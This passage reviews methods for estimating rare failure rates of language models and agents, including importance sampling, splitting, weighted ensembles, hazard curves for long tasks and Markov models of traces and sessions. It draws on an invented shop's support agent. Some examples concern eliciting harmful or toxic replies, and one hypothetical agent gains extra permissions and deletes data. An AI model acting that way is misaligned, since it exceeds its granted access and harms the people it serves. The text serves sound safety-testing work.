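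They also devised a method that does not need to find an input that produces the target token. It records the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, on ordinary inputs. It splits each input's activations into a part that pushes towards the target token and a remainder, then combines every push with every remainder. Ten thousand inputs give 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original inputs did. The method assumes that pushes and remainders are independent, which is only roughly true. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that it overestimates the rarest probabilities. On the same inputs, the searches often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero.

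Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to replies. They build the altered model by adding a vector to the activations that makes harmful answers more likely, then blend it with the original model to keep the importance weights from becoming extreme. With 500 to 1,000 replies per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples, so the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But 10,000 samples can only check probabilities down to about one in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests whose direct samples contained no harmful answer. Nobody has checked the estimate of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4.

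Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events and compared the results with independent estimates. They retrain the model in small steps that make the event more likely. A penalty limits how far the model moves from the original, and it tightens when the importance weights become unstable. Using GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters, they estimated the probabilities of more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For particular tokens with less than a one in ten million chance of appearing, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with retraining included.

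The individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, on average 95% of the estimates for events that rare were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. For a true rate of one in 100 million, the range would be about one in 1.6 billion to one in 6 million. A shop could use such an estimate to judge whether a failure is likely this year or this century, but not to compare two suppliers.

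*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that repeatedly makes small random changes to a reply, favouring those that raise a score. The paper used it to study the readability of short stories. When Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known probabilities, it never reached those rarer than about one in 100,000, because small changes to one reply seldom lead to a very different reply that also counts as the event.

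### Sampling the inputs most likely to fail

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) come closest to estimating the failure probability in use, because they estimate the average failure probability over a defined set of inputs. They varied the names and numbers in nine school maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. Failures were heavily clustered. For example, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on a problem about juggling balls involved the fraction 2/7.

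Their program first samples all versions equally. After each of ten rounds, it shifts towards the names and numbers that appeared in failures, and importance weights correct for the shift. In the best case, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this needed 156 times fewer samples than equal sampling. That gain appeared only when the model answered each question 16 times and the majority answer counted. With four answers per question, the gain on the same problem was a factor of only 1.06. Voting removes one-off mistakes and leaves the repeatable ones, which makes an agent B more like an agent A. Most other gains were below 10, and some were close to 1 where failures had no clear pattern.

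The method needs only questions and answers, so a company that rents its model could use it. The invented shop could generate test orders that vary by payment method, price, country and age, and replace the equal weights with shares from its own records. If two-card orders cause most failures, the program will concentrate its tests on them. But the shop runs its agent once per conversation, without a vote, and Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well in that case.

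### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a series of fairly common ones. It needs a score that rises as a case gets closer to failure. The tester draws a sample, keeps the tenth with the highest scores, and produces new cases that score at least as high as the lowest one kept. The tester then keeps the top tenth of the new cases and repeats the process until failures are common. The estimate is the product of the shares that passed each stage.

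Take a one-in-a-million failure and six stages, each with a probability of 0.1 and 1,000 independent samples. The squared relative error of one stage is 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The errors of the six stages roughly add:

relative error ≈ √(6 × 0.009) = 23%, from 6,000 samples.

Direct sampling has a squared relative error of about 1/(np), so it needs about 18.5 million samples to reach the same 0.054, 3,000 times as many as splitting.

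Real tests do not reach this ideal, partly because the new cases at each stage are modified copies of the survivors and so resemble one another. If 1,000 such cases are only as informative as 200 independent ones, the relative error rises from 23% to 52%, which would still be excellent for 6,000 samples.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use the same stage size and number of samples as the example. They study replies that run on far too long, so they score each reply by its length. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longest tenth of replies to the first 1,000 prompts had at least 878 tokens. The next two stages raised the threshold to 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the prompts in the last stage produced replies of 20,000 tokens or more. With 3,700 prompts, they estimated the share of replies that long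 at 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000.

In four tests that direct sampling could check, the average of five runs fell within the direct estimate's 95% interval. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those tests.

The estimates are weak evidence of how often customers would encounter failures, because the prompts are strings of 40 tokens that a program picks using random draws and a small helper model's vocabulary. Switching the helper model lowered the probability of endless repetition in Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, from 5.0% to 0.09%. Eshra and colleagues accept this limitation and present the figures as a common standard for comparing models, not as failure rates in deployment. The shop would need a program that generates realistic customer messages and can alter them gradually, which is much harder to build.

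Parulekar and Liu split in the space of activations, where small changes are easy to make. Their program works as follows:

1. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the activations near the last layer, and fits a distribution to them that allows for extreme values.
2. It scores each set of activations by how far the target token is ahead of, or behind, its strongest rival.
3. It sets a threshold, drops the sets below it, and replaces them with copies of the survivors.
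4. It moves each copy at random in a way that follows the fitted distribution, and rejects any move that falls below the threshold.
5. It raises the threshold until the target token wins, then multiplies the shares that survived.

They tested this on Wu and Hilton's problem, which used tiny models of one, two and four layers. Each set of inputs had 256 target tokens, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The reference values came from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each of eight sets. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in that many inputs, so the reference for the rarest tokens has a relative error of about 48%.

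Splitting avoided most of the zero estimates that the input searches returned, and on average its estimates were closer to the truth than those from recombining activations. But individual estimates were erratic, and the spread of errors across tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the method and model. Some of the large underestimates occurred because the fitted distribution had the wrong tail shape. The program can also reach activations that no real input would produce.

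### Scoring an estimate of one in a billion

Comparing such methods requires a way to score their errors, and the usual scores work poorly when probabilities are tiny. Squared error barely penalizes an estimate of zero. Squared error on a logarithmic scale gives the same penalty for being off by a factor of ten at any probability, but it is infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton handled zeros by adjusting each method's estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment used the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice.

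Parulekar and Liu propose a score that they call the shifted-power Bregman loss. For a true probability p and an estimate e, it is

penalty = p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to e.

The factor in front makes the penalty for an error of a given ratio about the same whether p is one in a thousand or one in a billion. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite at zero. The tester chooses α, which sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The score is "proper", meaning that a method minimises its expected penalty by reporting its actual best estimate. The table shows the score for a true probability of one in a million, using the paper's values of ε.

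| Estimate | Squared error | Squared log error (base 10) | Penalty, α = 1.5 | Penalty, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Zero | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | Infinite | About 1,070 | About 3 million |

An estimate that is ten times too high has about 80 times the squared error of an estimate of zero, but for safety, the estimate of zero is the worse mistake.

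Which method scored better depended on α. With α = 1.5, splitting scored better than the recombining method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. With α = 2, the recombining method scored better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A shop deciding whether to let an agent pay refunds unsupervised would rather overestimate than underestimate, provided the estimate isn't so high that no agent would ever pass. Computing the score requires the true probability, so the shop can use scores from published tests to choose a method, but it can't use the score to find out how far off its own estimate is.

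### Weighted ensemble sampling

Splitting can also work on a reply while the model is writing it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the original model generates every token and the program only chooses which unfinished replies get more continuations.

The method starts N replies, each with a weight of 1/N, and pauses them at regular checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it groups replies that seem about equally likely to fail and gives each group about the same number of places. It fills each group's places by drawing from its replies in proportion to their weights, so it copies some and drops others. The replies drawn share the group's total weight equally, which keeps that total unchanged. When all the replies are complete, the estimated failure rate is the total weight of those that failed.

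In an invented case, 98 of 100 unfinished replies look ordinary and 2 look worrying. After sorting, each group has 50 replies, so each ordinary reply has a weight of 0.98 / 50 = 0.0196 and each worrying one has a weight of 0.02 / 50 = 0.0004. If 5 of the worrying replies and none of the ordinary ones fail, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%. The average over many repetitions is correct however the program forms the groups, but poorly chosen groups make individual estimates vary greatly.

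Liu and colleagues tested this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, and estimated how often one opening would lead to a toxic story. The reference value was 1.24 in 100,000, based on about a million direct samples. Each estimate used 14,336 samples.

| How the program grouped unfinished stories | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Efficiency compared with direct sampling |
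|---|---|---|---|
| By activations, then by toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.2 times |
| By toxicity score throughout | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.4 times |
| At random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.2 times |

The best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, while the ideal would be 3,000 times as efficient. The standard deviation of its individual estimates was 1.5 times the true value. The paper reports an error of 4.2%, but this is the difference between the average of 40 runs and a reference value. That reference was estimated from 13 toxic stories and has a relative error of about 28%, so the close match is partly luck.

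They also tested harmful requests on two larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate and five runs. For three kinds of request on Llama, with failure rates from 0.25% to 3.8%, the average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, much less than those from two importance sampling methods. Direct sampling would have been harder to beat. At a failure rate of 2.6%, 1,024 direct samples give a standard deviation of 0.50 percentage points, about the same as the weighted ensemble's 0.52. The ensemble seems to have had a real advantage over direct sampling only on the rarest of the three, and five runs are too few to say how large.

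The method also lets a shop that revises its definition of failure apply the new definition to the old sample, because all replies come from the original model. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story to cover more than six times as many cases, the estimates from reused samples stayed within about 2% of the reference for the versions that began with activations. Those from the importance sampling methods were about 60% too low, because their altered models had concentrated on the original kind of failure.

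### What breaks the ideal

In the story experiment, using the toxicity score as a guide from the start was worse than direct sampling, even though the same score defined a failure. The early part of a story has nothing toxic to detect, so the program copied and dropped replies almost at random. The invented shop would have the same trouble with a refund paid to a stranger, because a score based on the payment would stay at zero until the payment was made. It would need a score for earlier signs, such as skipping the identity check or looking up a second customer's record.

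A guiding score can also capture one route to failure and miss another. Suppose half of the one-in-a-million wrong promises come from misreading a date and half from mixing up two customers. The altered model misreads dates one time in ten but mixes up customers only once in ten million. A thousand runs will almost always show about 100 misread dates and no customer mix-ups, so the estimate will be half the true value, with a misleadingly small error bar of about 10%. In about one such test in 10,000, a customer mix-up will appear with a weight of 5 and make the estimate about 5,000 times too high. The method is correct on average only because these rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates.

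The tester cannot detect this problem from the sample, because only the missing cases would reveal it. Yang and colleagues say that the weights they observe cannot certify that no route is missing. They recommend a guiding signal that is too broad over one that is too narrow. To study an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, they would push it towards every delete command, because false alarms only waste computing time. The shop could likewise push its agent towards all payments. It could also run several searches from different starting points and plant known failures of various kinds to see which ones the search reaches.

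The third obstacle is that a company renting access to a model usually cannot change its weights or read its activations, which rules out most of the methods that have estimated the smallest probabilities.

| Work | What varies in the test | Models | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Requests and replies | Claude 3 and 3.5 | Token probabilities, or many repeated replies |
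| Angell and colleagues | Replies to one request | Five small open models | The model's weights |
| Yang and colleagues | Replies to one request | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | The model's weights |
| Parulekar and Liu | Random inputs | One to four layers | Activations |
| Liu and colleagues | Replies to one request | Up to 8 billion parameters | Activations, and control over unfinished replies |
| Kim and colleagues | Maths problems and replies | Three small models | Questions and answers |
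| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts | Ten open models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompts and replies |

Model developers have the access needed to produce such estimates for their customers, but they would still lack each customer's operational profile. A developer could estimate f(x) precisely for 500 random messages from the shop's log and average the results, which would work well for agent B. For agent A, only one message in a million is dangerous, so the sample would almost certainly contain none and all 500 estimates would be zero.

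### Agents that use tools

None of these seven experiments measured the failure rate of an agent working with tools. Yang and colleagues introduce their method with the example of agents that delete databases, but test it on text from two small models. Jones and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about actions, but the model only picks an answer. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, but leave the experiment to later work.

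In principle, importance sampling also works for agent runs. The probability of a run is the probability of everything the model writes multiplied by the probability of everything the tools and the customer send back. Altering the model changes only the first factor, so the second cancels out of the weight, as long as the tools and the customer respond in the same way to the same actions. But the weights of successive steps multiply, which shrinks the effective sample size. If the weight at each step averages 1 with a variance of 0.2, and the steps are independent, the effective sample size is about 1/38 of the number of runs after 20 steps and about one 80-millionth after 100.

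Splitting avoids those products, but it requires copying an unfinished run, including the order records, the messages so far and the state of every tool. The shop could do this in a simulation that saves and restores its database, but not with a live payment system.

For now, the shop could reasonably use Kim and colleagues' method on simulated orders to find clusters of failures and measure them with fewer runs. The shop has no tested way to show that its agent reveals an address less than once in ten million conversations. As with refunds to strangers, a separate program would have to guard against such leaks, in this case by checking the customer's identity before the agent can read the address.

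## What changes when tasks are long or affect one another?

An agent may need three steps to look up an order and fifty to sort out a disputed refund, and each extra step gives it another chance to make a mistake. Some agents also work through many tasks in one session, where a mistake in one task can cause the next to fail. Task length mainly affects how often an agent fails, while dependence between tasks also affects how much the shop can learn from a given number of tests.

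### The same risk at every step

In the simplest model, an agent has the same chance h at every step of making a mistake it never recovers from. Its chance of getting through T steps is then (1 − h)^T. Under this model, an agent that fails on 1% of five-step tasks would fail on about 10% of fifty-step tasks.

Engineers call the risk that a run fails at a given moment, if it has survived until then, the hazard. If the hazard is constant, the agent has a half-life. For example, if half of its runs survive an hour of work, a quarter survive two hours.

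*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied this model to 170 tasks from METR, a research organisation that studies how long a task agents can complete. METR measures a task's length by the time a person needs to complete the task. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It is not how long the agent can work on its own, as METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) stresses.

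With a constant hazard, the success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t / T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length squares the success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so it should have completed 80% of 19-minute tasks. METR put its 80% horizon at 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough for such noisy data. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can sink the whole, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

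People did not fit the constant-hazard model. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than a fifth of those that took 12. Ord says the model predicts 6.25% for 12 hours, but by his rule that doubling a task's length squares the success rate, it predicts about 0.4%. People therefore departed from the model even further than he thought.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

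Agents do not fit it perfectly either. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard predicts about three times. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull:

S(t) = exp( −(t/s)^κ ).

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls during a task if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded from these results that his constant-hazard model was probably wrong.

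METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β). The table compares the three curves for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon (T₅₀) of one hour.

| Length of task | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.9% | 94.2% | 96.4% |
| 15 minutes | 84.1% | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6.3% | 20.3% | 24.8% |
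| 8 hours | 0.4% | 8.9% | 15.9% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves nearly match at 15 minutes, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of four. For the curves that Hamilton fitted to real data, the factor is 20, according to Ord. The data do not show which curve is right, since each fitted better for seven of the 14 language models that Hamilton compared. Kwa and colleagues had already warned that they could not confidently measure horizons even at 95% success.

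METR has since enlarged its set of tasks, but the human times are uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new set has 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, and that METR measured human times for only 5 of those 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even this set as nearly saturated. Statistical choices also affect the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that correcting one mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

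Time horizons are still useful for tracking progress, but a shop cannot get its failure probability from them. GPT-5.2, for example, has a fitted 50% horizon of about 17 hours. Its 99% horizon is about one minute under the log-logistic curve with the fitted slope, but 15 minutes under a constant hazard. A shop with short tasks that must nearly always succeed should test those tasks directly.

### Falling risk, or easier tasks?

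Even a perfectly measured curve would not show whether the risk falls during an individual task. Suppose half of the invented agent's tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at every step and the other half carry a 9% risk. The average risk at the first step is 5%. By the twenty-first step, most runs of the harder tasks have failed, so the remaining runs are mainly easy ones and the average risk is 2.3%, even though the risk within each task has not changed.

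Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Ruiqi Zhao (not the Zhao cited so far) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less could come equally well from tasks that each have a constant hazard or from tasks whose hazard rises. Hamilton's κ therefore describes the whole collection of tasks and cannot show how the hazard changes within a single task.

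Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as risky as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task. More generally, suppose each task has a Weibull hazard with shape k and its own level of difficulty. Then

chance that two runs of length t both succeed = S( 2^(1/k) · t ).

The multiplier 2^(1/k) is larger than 2 if the hazard falls during a task and smaller than 2 if it rises. For GPT-5 on METR's original tasks, Ruiqi Zhao estimates a multiplier of about 1.23, which means that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed about as often as one run of a 74-minute task. The 95% interval is 65 to 87 minutes, well below the two hours that a constant hazard would give.

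The other four leading models in that data also had multipliers clearly below 2. Faults shared by runs launched together would make the hazard seem to rise, so these estimates use only pairs of runs from different batches. In METR's larger set, three of the five leading models with enough such pairs also had multipliers clearly below 2. But when Ruiqi Zhao used all pairs and kept only tasks with measured human times, none of ten models did. Neither set showed clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model.

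Difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a person needs, so that the agent almost always completes tasks up to some length and almost never completes longer ones. Nguyen and Fithian, whose analysis Ruiqi Zhao cites, found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Much of the failure on long tasks may therefore come from tasks that the agent cannot do at all, rather than from chance errors along the way. It would be premature to conclude that agents get worse as they work, because that assumes a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. To find out whether they do get worse, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths.

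### Ten models on tasks of four lengths

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested the effect of task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with 33 for each combination of subject and length. Ten open-weight models tried each task three times with each of two scaffolds, which gave 23,392 completed runs. The table shows success rates with the standard scaffold.

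| Time a person needs | Average of ten models | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 84.8% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | 79.8% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster as tasks get longer than it would under a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failure per unit of time. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. They treat the 30-to-120-minute tasks as about four times as long, so a constant hazard would give a success rate of 0.758⁴ = 33.0%. The observed rate was 22.2%.

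The factor of four is too small for their own groups. A task of at least 30 minutes is at least six times as long as one of at most 5 minutes, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of at most 0.758⁶ = 19.0%, below the observed rate. For the longest group, the factor is at least 24. A constant hazard then predicts at most 0.1% for Qwen3 30B, which completed 34.3%, and at most 17% for DeepSeek V3, which completed 79.8%. As tasks took humans longer, success fell much more slowly than a constant hazard implies.

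Part of the reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much work an agent has to do. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. The models' scores, which give credit for finished subtasks, fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. An organization should therefore record how many steps its own tasks take, and treat long and short tasks as separate classes in its operational profile.

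Khanal and colleagues also argue that early mistakes persist and cause later ones. They cite GLM-4.5 Air, which ended 25% of its runs on the longest tasks before finishing the first subtask, compared with 1% on the shortest. A simpler explanation is that the longest tasks were harder from the start. The test program also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, a limit that long tasks are more likely to reach.

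Another measure in the study is meant to detect when an agent loses track of what it is doing, which would suddenly raise the hazard. It is based on disorganised tool use, and it flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks but no runs by several much weaker models. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that strong models attempt more ambitious strategies. But the threshold is so low that five consecutive calls can cross it if they include four different tools. An agent can meet that condition in normal work by listing a folder, reading a file, changing it and running a test. The measure may therefore just flag agents that use a wider range of tools.

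One of the two scaffolds compared gave the agent a notepad whose contents it saw at every step. On the two groups of longer tasks, the notepad did not raise any of the ten models' partial scores, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's by 0.14. A team that adds a memory for long tasks should test whether it improves the agent's performance.

### Measuring the risk at each step

If the shop can tell which step a run went wrong at, it can estimate the hazard at step t without using human time, by dividing the number of runs that first failed at step t by the number that reached it. If 400 test runs reach step 10 and 4 of them fail there, the hazard at step 10 is 1%.

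With few runs per step these estimates jump about, and a regression can smooth them:

log( h(t) / (1 − h(t)) ) = α_t + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here α_t sets the basic risk at step t, and the x terms describe the run, for example which language model it used. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this kind of regression for episodes of up to 20 steps, although it times an agent's first "claim", which ends the episode. Runs without a claim count as survivors up to step 20. The regression can separate easy tasks from hard ones only if the shop has recorded what makes them hard. Otherwise, the hazard may still appear to fall because the hard runs have dropped out.

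### Turning recorded steps into a Markov chain

Steps also differ in kind. An agent that has just received an error message is probably in more danger than one reading an order. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, describe a program called TraceToChain that uses such differences. It works from traces, which are step-by-step records of runs:

1. It describes each step by features such as the tool used, any error code, and whether the agent was retrying.
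2. It clusters similar steps into states.
3. It counts how often each state leads to each other state, to success or to failure.
4. It turns the counts into probabilities, after adding one imaginary transition of every kind so that no probability is exactly zero.

The result is an absorbing Markov chain. "Markov" means that the next step depends only on the current state, and "absorbing" means that a run which reaches success or failure stays there. A chain for the invented support agent might look like this:

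| Current state (invented figures) | Next: ordinary work | Next: handling an error | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 70% | 5% | 24.9% | 0.1% |
| Handling an error | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

Let Q be the two-by-two matrix in the middle of the table and r the column of success probabilities. The matrix Q^t gives the chance of being in each working state after t steps. Adding these up over all steps gives the expected number of visits to each state:

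N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)^−1,

where I is the identity matrix. For a run that starts with ordinary work, N gives 3.889 ordinary steps and 0.278 steps of handling errors. Only ordinary steps can lead directly to success, so the chance of eventual success is 3.889 × 0.249 = 96.8%. The failure probability is 3.2%, of which 2.8 points come from handling errors.

The shop can also use the chain to estimate the effects of changes. If the agent could take at most d steps, its success probability would be the entry for the starting state in (I − Q^d) N r. With a limit of ten steps, that is 90.5%. If the developers halved the failure rate in error handling to 5%, and the runs that no longer failed there returned to ordinary work, the overall failure probability would fall from 3.2% to 1.8%. The shop would still have to test the new version, since a repair can change other probabilities in the table.

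Tran-Truong and Le tested the program on seven simulated agent frameworks. For each, they generated 400 traces, fitted a chain to half and used it to predict the other half. They compared the predicted and observed shares of runs that had succeeded by each step, up to step 50. The largest gap was 5.3 percentage points, and the median across the seven frameworks was 4.8 points.

With only 200 test traces, chance alone can produce gaps of that size, so this is a good result. But the traces came from Markov chains, so the model was guaranteed to have the right form. Tran-Truong and Le left tests on real traces from SWE-bench and τ-bench, two common agent benchmarks, for later work. An error of five percentage points would also be too large for a shop trying to distinguish a 1% failure probability from 3%.

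Memory is the main reason to doubt that real agents follow such a chain. An agent may misread an order number at step 2 and use it for a refund at step 9. The steps in between look ordinary, so the chain can't account for the mistake's later effect unless one of its states records the mistake. TraceToChain tests whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves the predictions. In 15 simulated sets of traces with that longer memory, this test rejected the simple chain every time, while a test based only on when runs succeeded never did. Both tests could miss a dependence spanning seven steps.

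The basic chain also gives every request the same chance of success, so it cannot describe an agent that always fails on the same few requests. The shop could fit a separate chain for each class of request if it had enough traces.

### Tasks that share a session

So far, every task has started fresh. Suppose the shop also gives its staff an assistant that keeps one session open all day, and the shop counts each request as a demand. A misunderstanding at ten o'clock may remain in the model's input and cause more failures until someone starts a new session.

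A hidden Markov model describes this with states that nobody observes directly. Say the session is in either a good state, where tasks succeed 99% of the time, or a bad state, where they succeed 80% of the time. After each task, a good state persists with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.5. These figures are invented. In the long run the session spends 10/11 of its tasks in the good state, so the average success rate is

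(10/11) × 99% + (1/11) × 80% = 97.3%.

To find the chance of n successes in a row, write R_s(n) for that chance when the session starts in state s, θ_s for the success rate in that state, and A for the probabilities of moving between states. Then R_s(1) = θ_s, and for longer stretches

R_s(n) = θ_s · Σ A(s, s′) · R_s′(n − 1), summed over the next states s′.

To complete all n tasks, the agent has to succeed at the current task and then at the remaining n − 1 from whichever state comes next. For ten tasks, the chance of this is 79.5% starting from the good state and 55.3% from the bad one, or 77.3% on average. If the tasks were independent and had the same average success rate, the chance would be 0.973¹⁰, or 75.8%.

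Clustering therefore makes ten tasks without a failure slightly more likely. The expected number of failures in ten tasks is 0.27 either way, but clustering puts more of them in the same stretch, which leaves more stretches with none. After one failure, the next task has a 7.7% chance of failing, nearly three times the average. The staff would benefit from starting a new session after a failure, if that really returns the assistant to the good state.

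Clustering also makes each result less informative, because neighbouring tasks partly repeat the same information. The table adds a more persistent case, in which the good state continues with probability 0.995 and the bad state with probability 0.95. The long-run success rate is 97.3% in every row.

| Sessions (invented figures) | Ten successes in a row | Effective sample size of 1,000 tasks | Standard error of the failure rate |
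|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks | 75.8% | 1,000 | 0.52 points |
| The example above | 77.3% | 845 | 0.56 points |
| Stickier states | 82.1% | 206 | 1.14 points |

In the original example, ignoring the dependence makes a confidence interval about 8% too narrow, which hardly matters. When the states last longer, the correct interval is 2.2 times as wide as the one that ignores dependence. The size of the error depends on how long bad spells last as well as on how bad they are.

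The failure rate also depends on the starting state. If every session begins in the good state, the first task fails 1% of the time, the second fails about 2% of the time, and the rate approaches 2.7% for later tasks. A benchmark that resets the assistant before every task would measure a 1% failure rate, little more than a third of the rate in a long session.

### One long conversation with Claude and GPT-5.2

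Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues added hidden states to HIP-LLM, the method that combines usage weights with partial pooling. They tested the extended method on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each language model worked through two sets of reading questions in one continuous conversation and two sets of programming problems in another.

The researchers chose the number of hidden states by fitting the model to the first 70% of each conversation and checking how much probability it assigned to the outcomes in the rest. The model predicted better with more than one state for Claude's reading and GPT-5.2's programming, and they used three. One state was best for the other two conversations, so treating the tasks as independent worked at least as well there.

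For Claude's reading, the three-state model made the whole set of held-out outcomes only about 1.2 times as probable as the one-state model did (the log probability rose from −72.427 to −72.215). For GPT-5.2's programming, the factor was 1.3. This is very weak evidence that tasks affected one another.

The choice of model still had a large effect on the stated uncertainty. The three-state model estimated Claude's success rate in reading at 89.3%, with a 95% interval 21.8 percentage points wide. The independent model gave a visibly narrower interval, and the paper attributes the difference to dependence between tasks.

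Two of its own checks point to another explanation. The researchers shuffled Claude's results and fitted the three-state model again. Shuffling destroys any link between neighbouring tasks, so the interval should have narrowed if dependence had made it wide. It widened slightly, to 22.8 points. (Shuffling whole blocks of tasks, which keeps some neighbours together, narrowed it to 20.5.)

The other check used simulated data, so the researchers knew whether the tasks were dependent:

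| Simulated tasks | Model | Error in the estimate, in points | Width of the 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | Three hidden states | 0.06 | 16.2 |
| Dependent | Independent | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Independent | Three hidden states | 2.17 | 14.6 |
| Independent | Independent | 0.80 | 2.6 |

The three-state model gave wide intervals even when the tasks were independent. Much of the width seems to come from estimating three sets of success rates and the movements between them, whether or not the data require it. But on the dependent data, it predicted later outcomes far better than the model that assumes independence. Comparing predictions can therefore detect strong dependence, and is a much better test for dependence than the width of the interval.

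The states fitted to Claude's reading also look doubtful. In one of them Claude succeeded only 16% of the time, and under the model each stretch in that state lasts about 16 tasks on average. If the published transition probabilities held over a long run, Claude would spend more than a fifth of its time in that state and succeed on only about 69% of tasks overall, far below the estimated 89.3%. The conversation probably contained too few bad stretches to estimate those probabilities precisely.

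Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, not as direct evidence about real sessions. Their conversations ran through one benchmark and then another, in an order no user would choose. They also assumed that the kind of task that comes next does not depend on how the session is going. In practice, a programmer whose assistant writes faulty code will next ask it to find the fault, so a failure can lead to a harder request.

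### Testing for dependence at the shop

The shop can test more directly whether long sessions cause failures by taking a random sample of requests and running each one twice, once in a fresh session and once after ten other requests from the log. If requests fail more often in the second case, the longer session is causing the extra failures, because the requests are the same. Comparing morning and afternoon failure rates would not show this, since staff may save their hardest questions for later in the day.

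The shop can sample whole sessions and calculate a clustered standard error, treating each session as one cluster, so it doesn't need hidden states to estimate the failure rate itself. This method allows for any dependence within a session, as long as the sample contains enough sessions and the sessions are independent of one another. If the shop mainly cares about whether a whole session goes well, it can count each session as one demand, but it will then learn less about when things start to go wrong.

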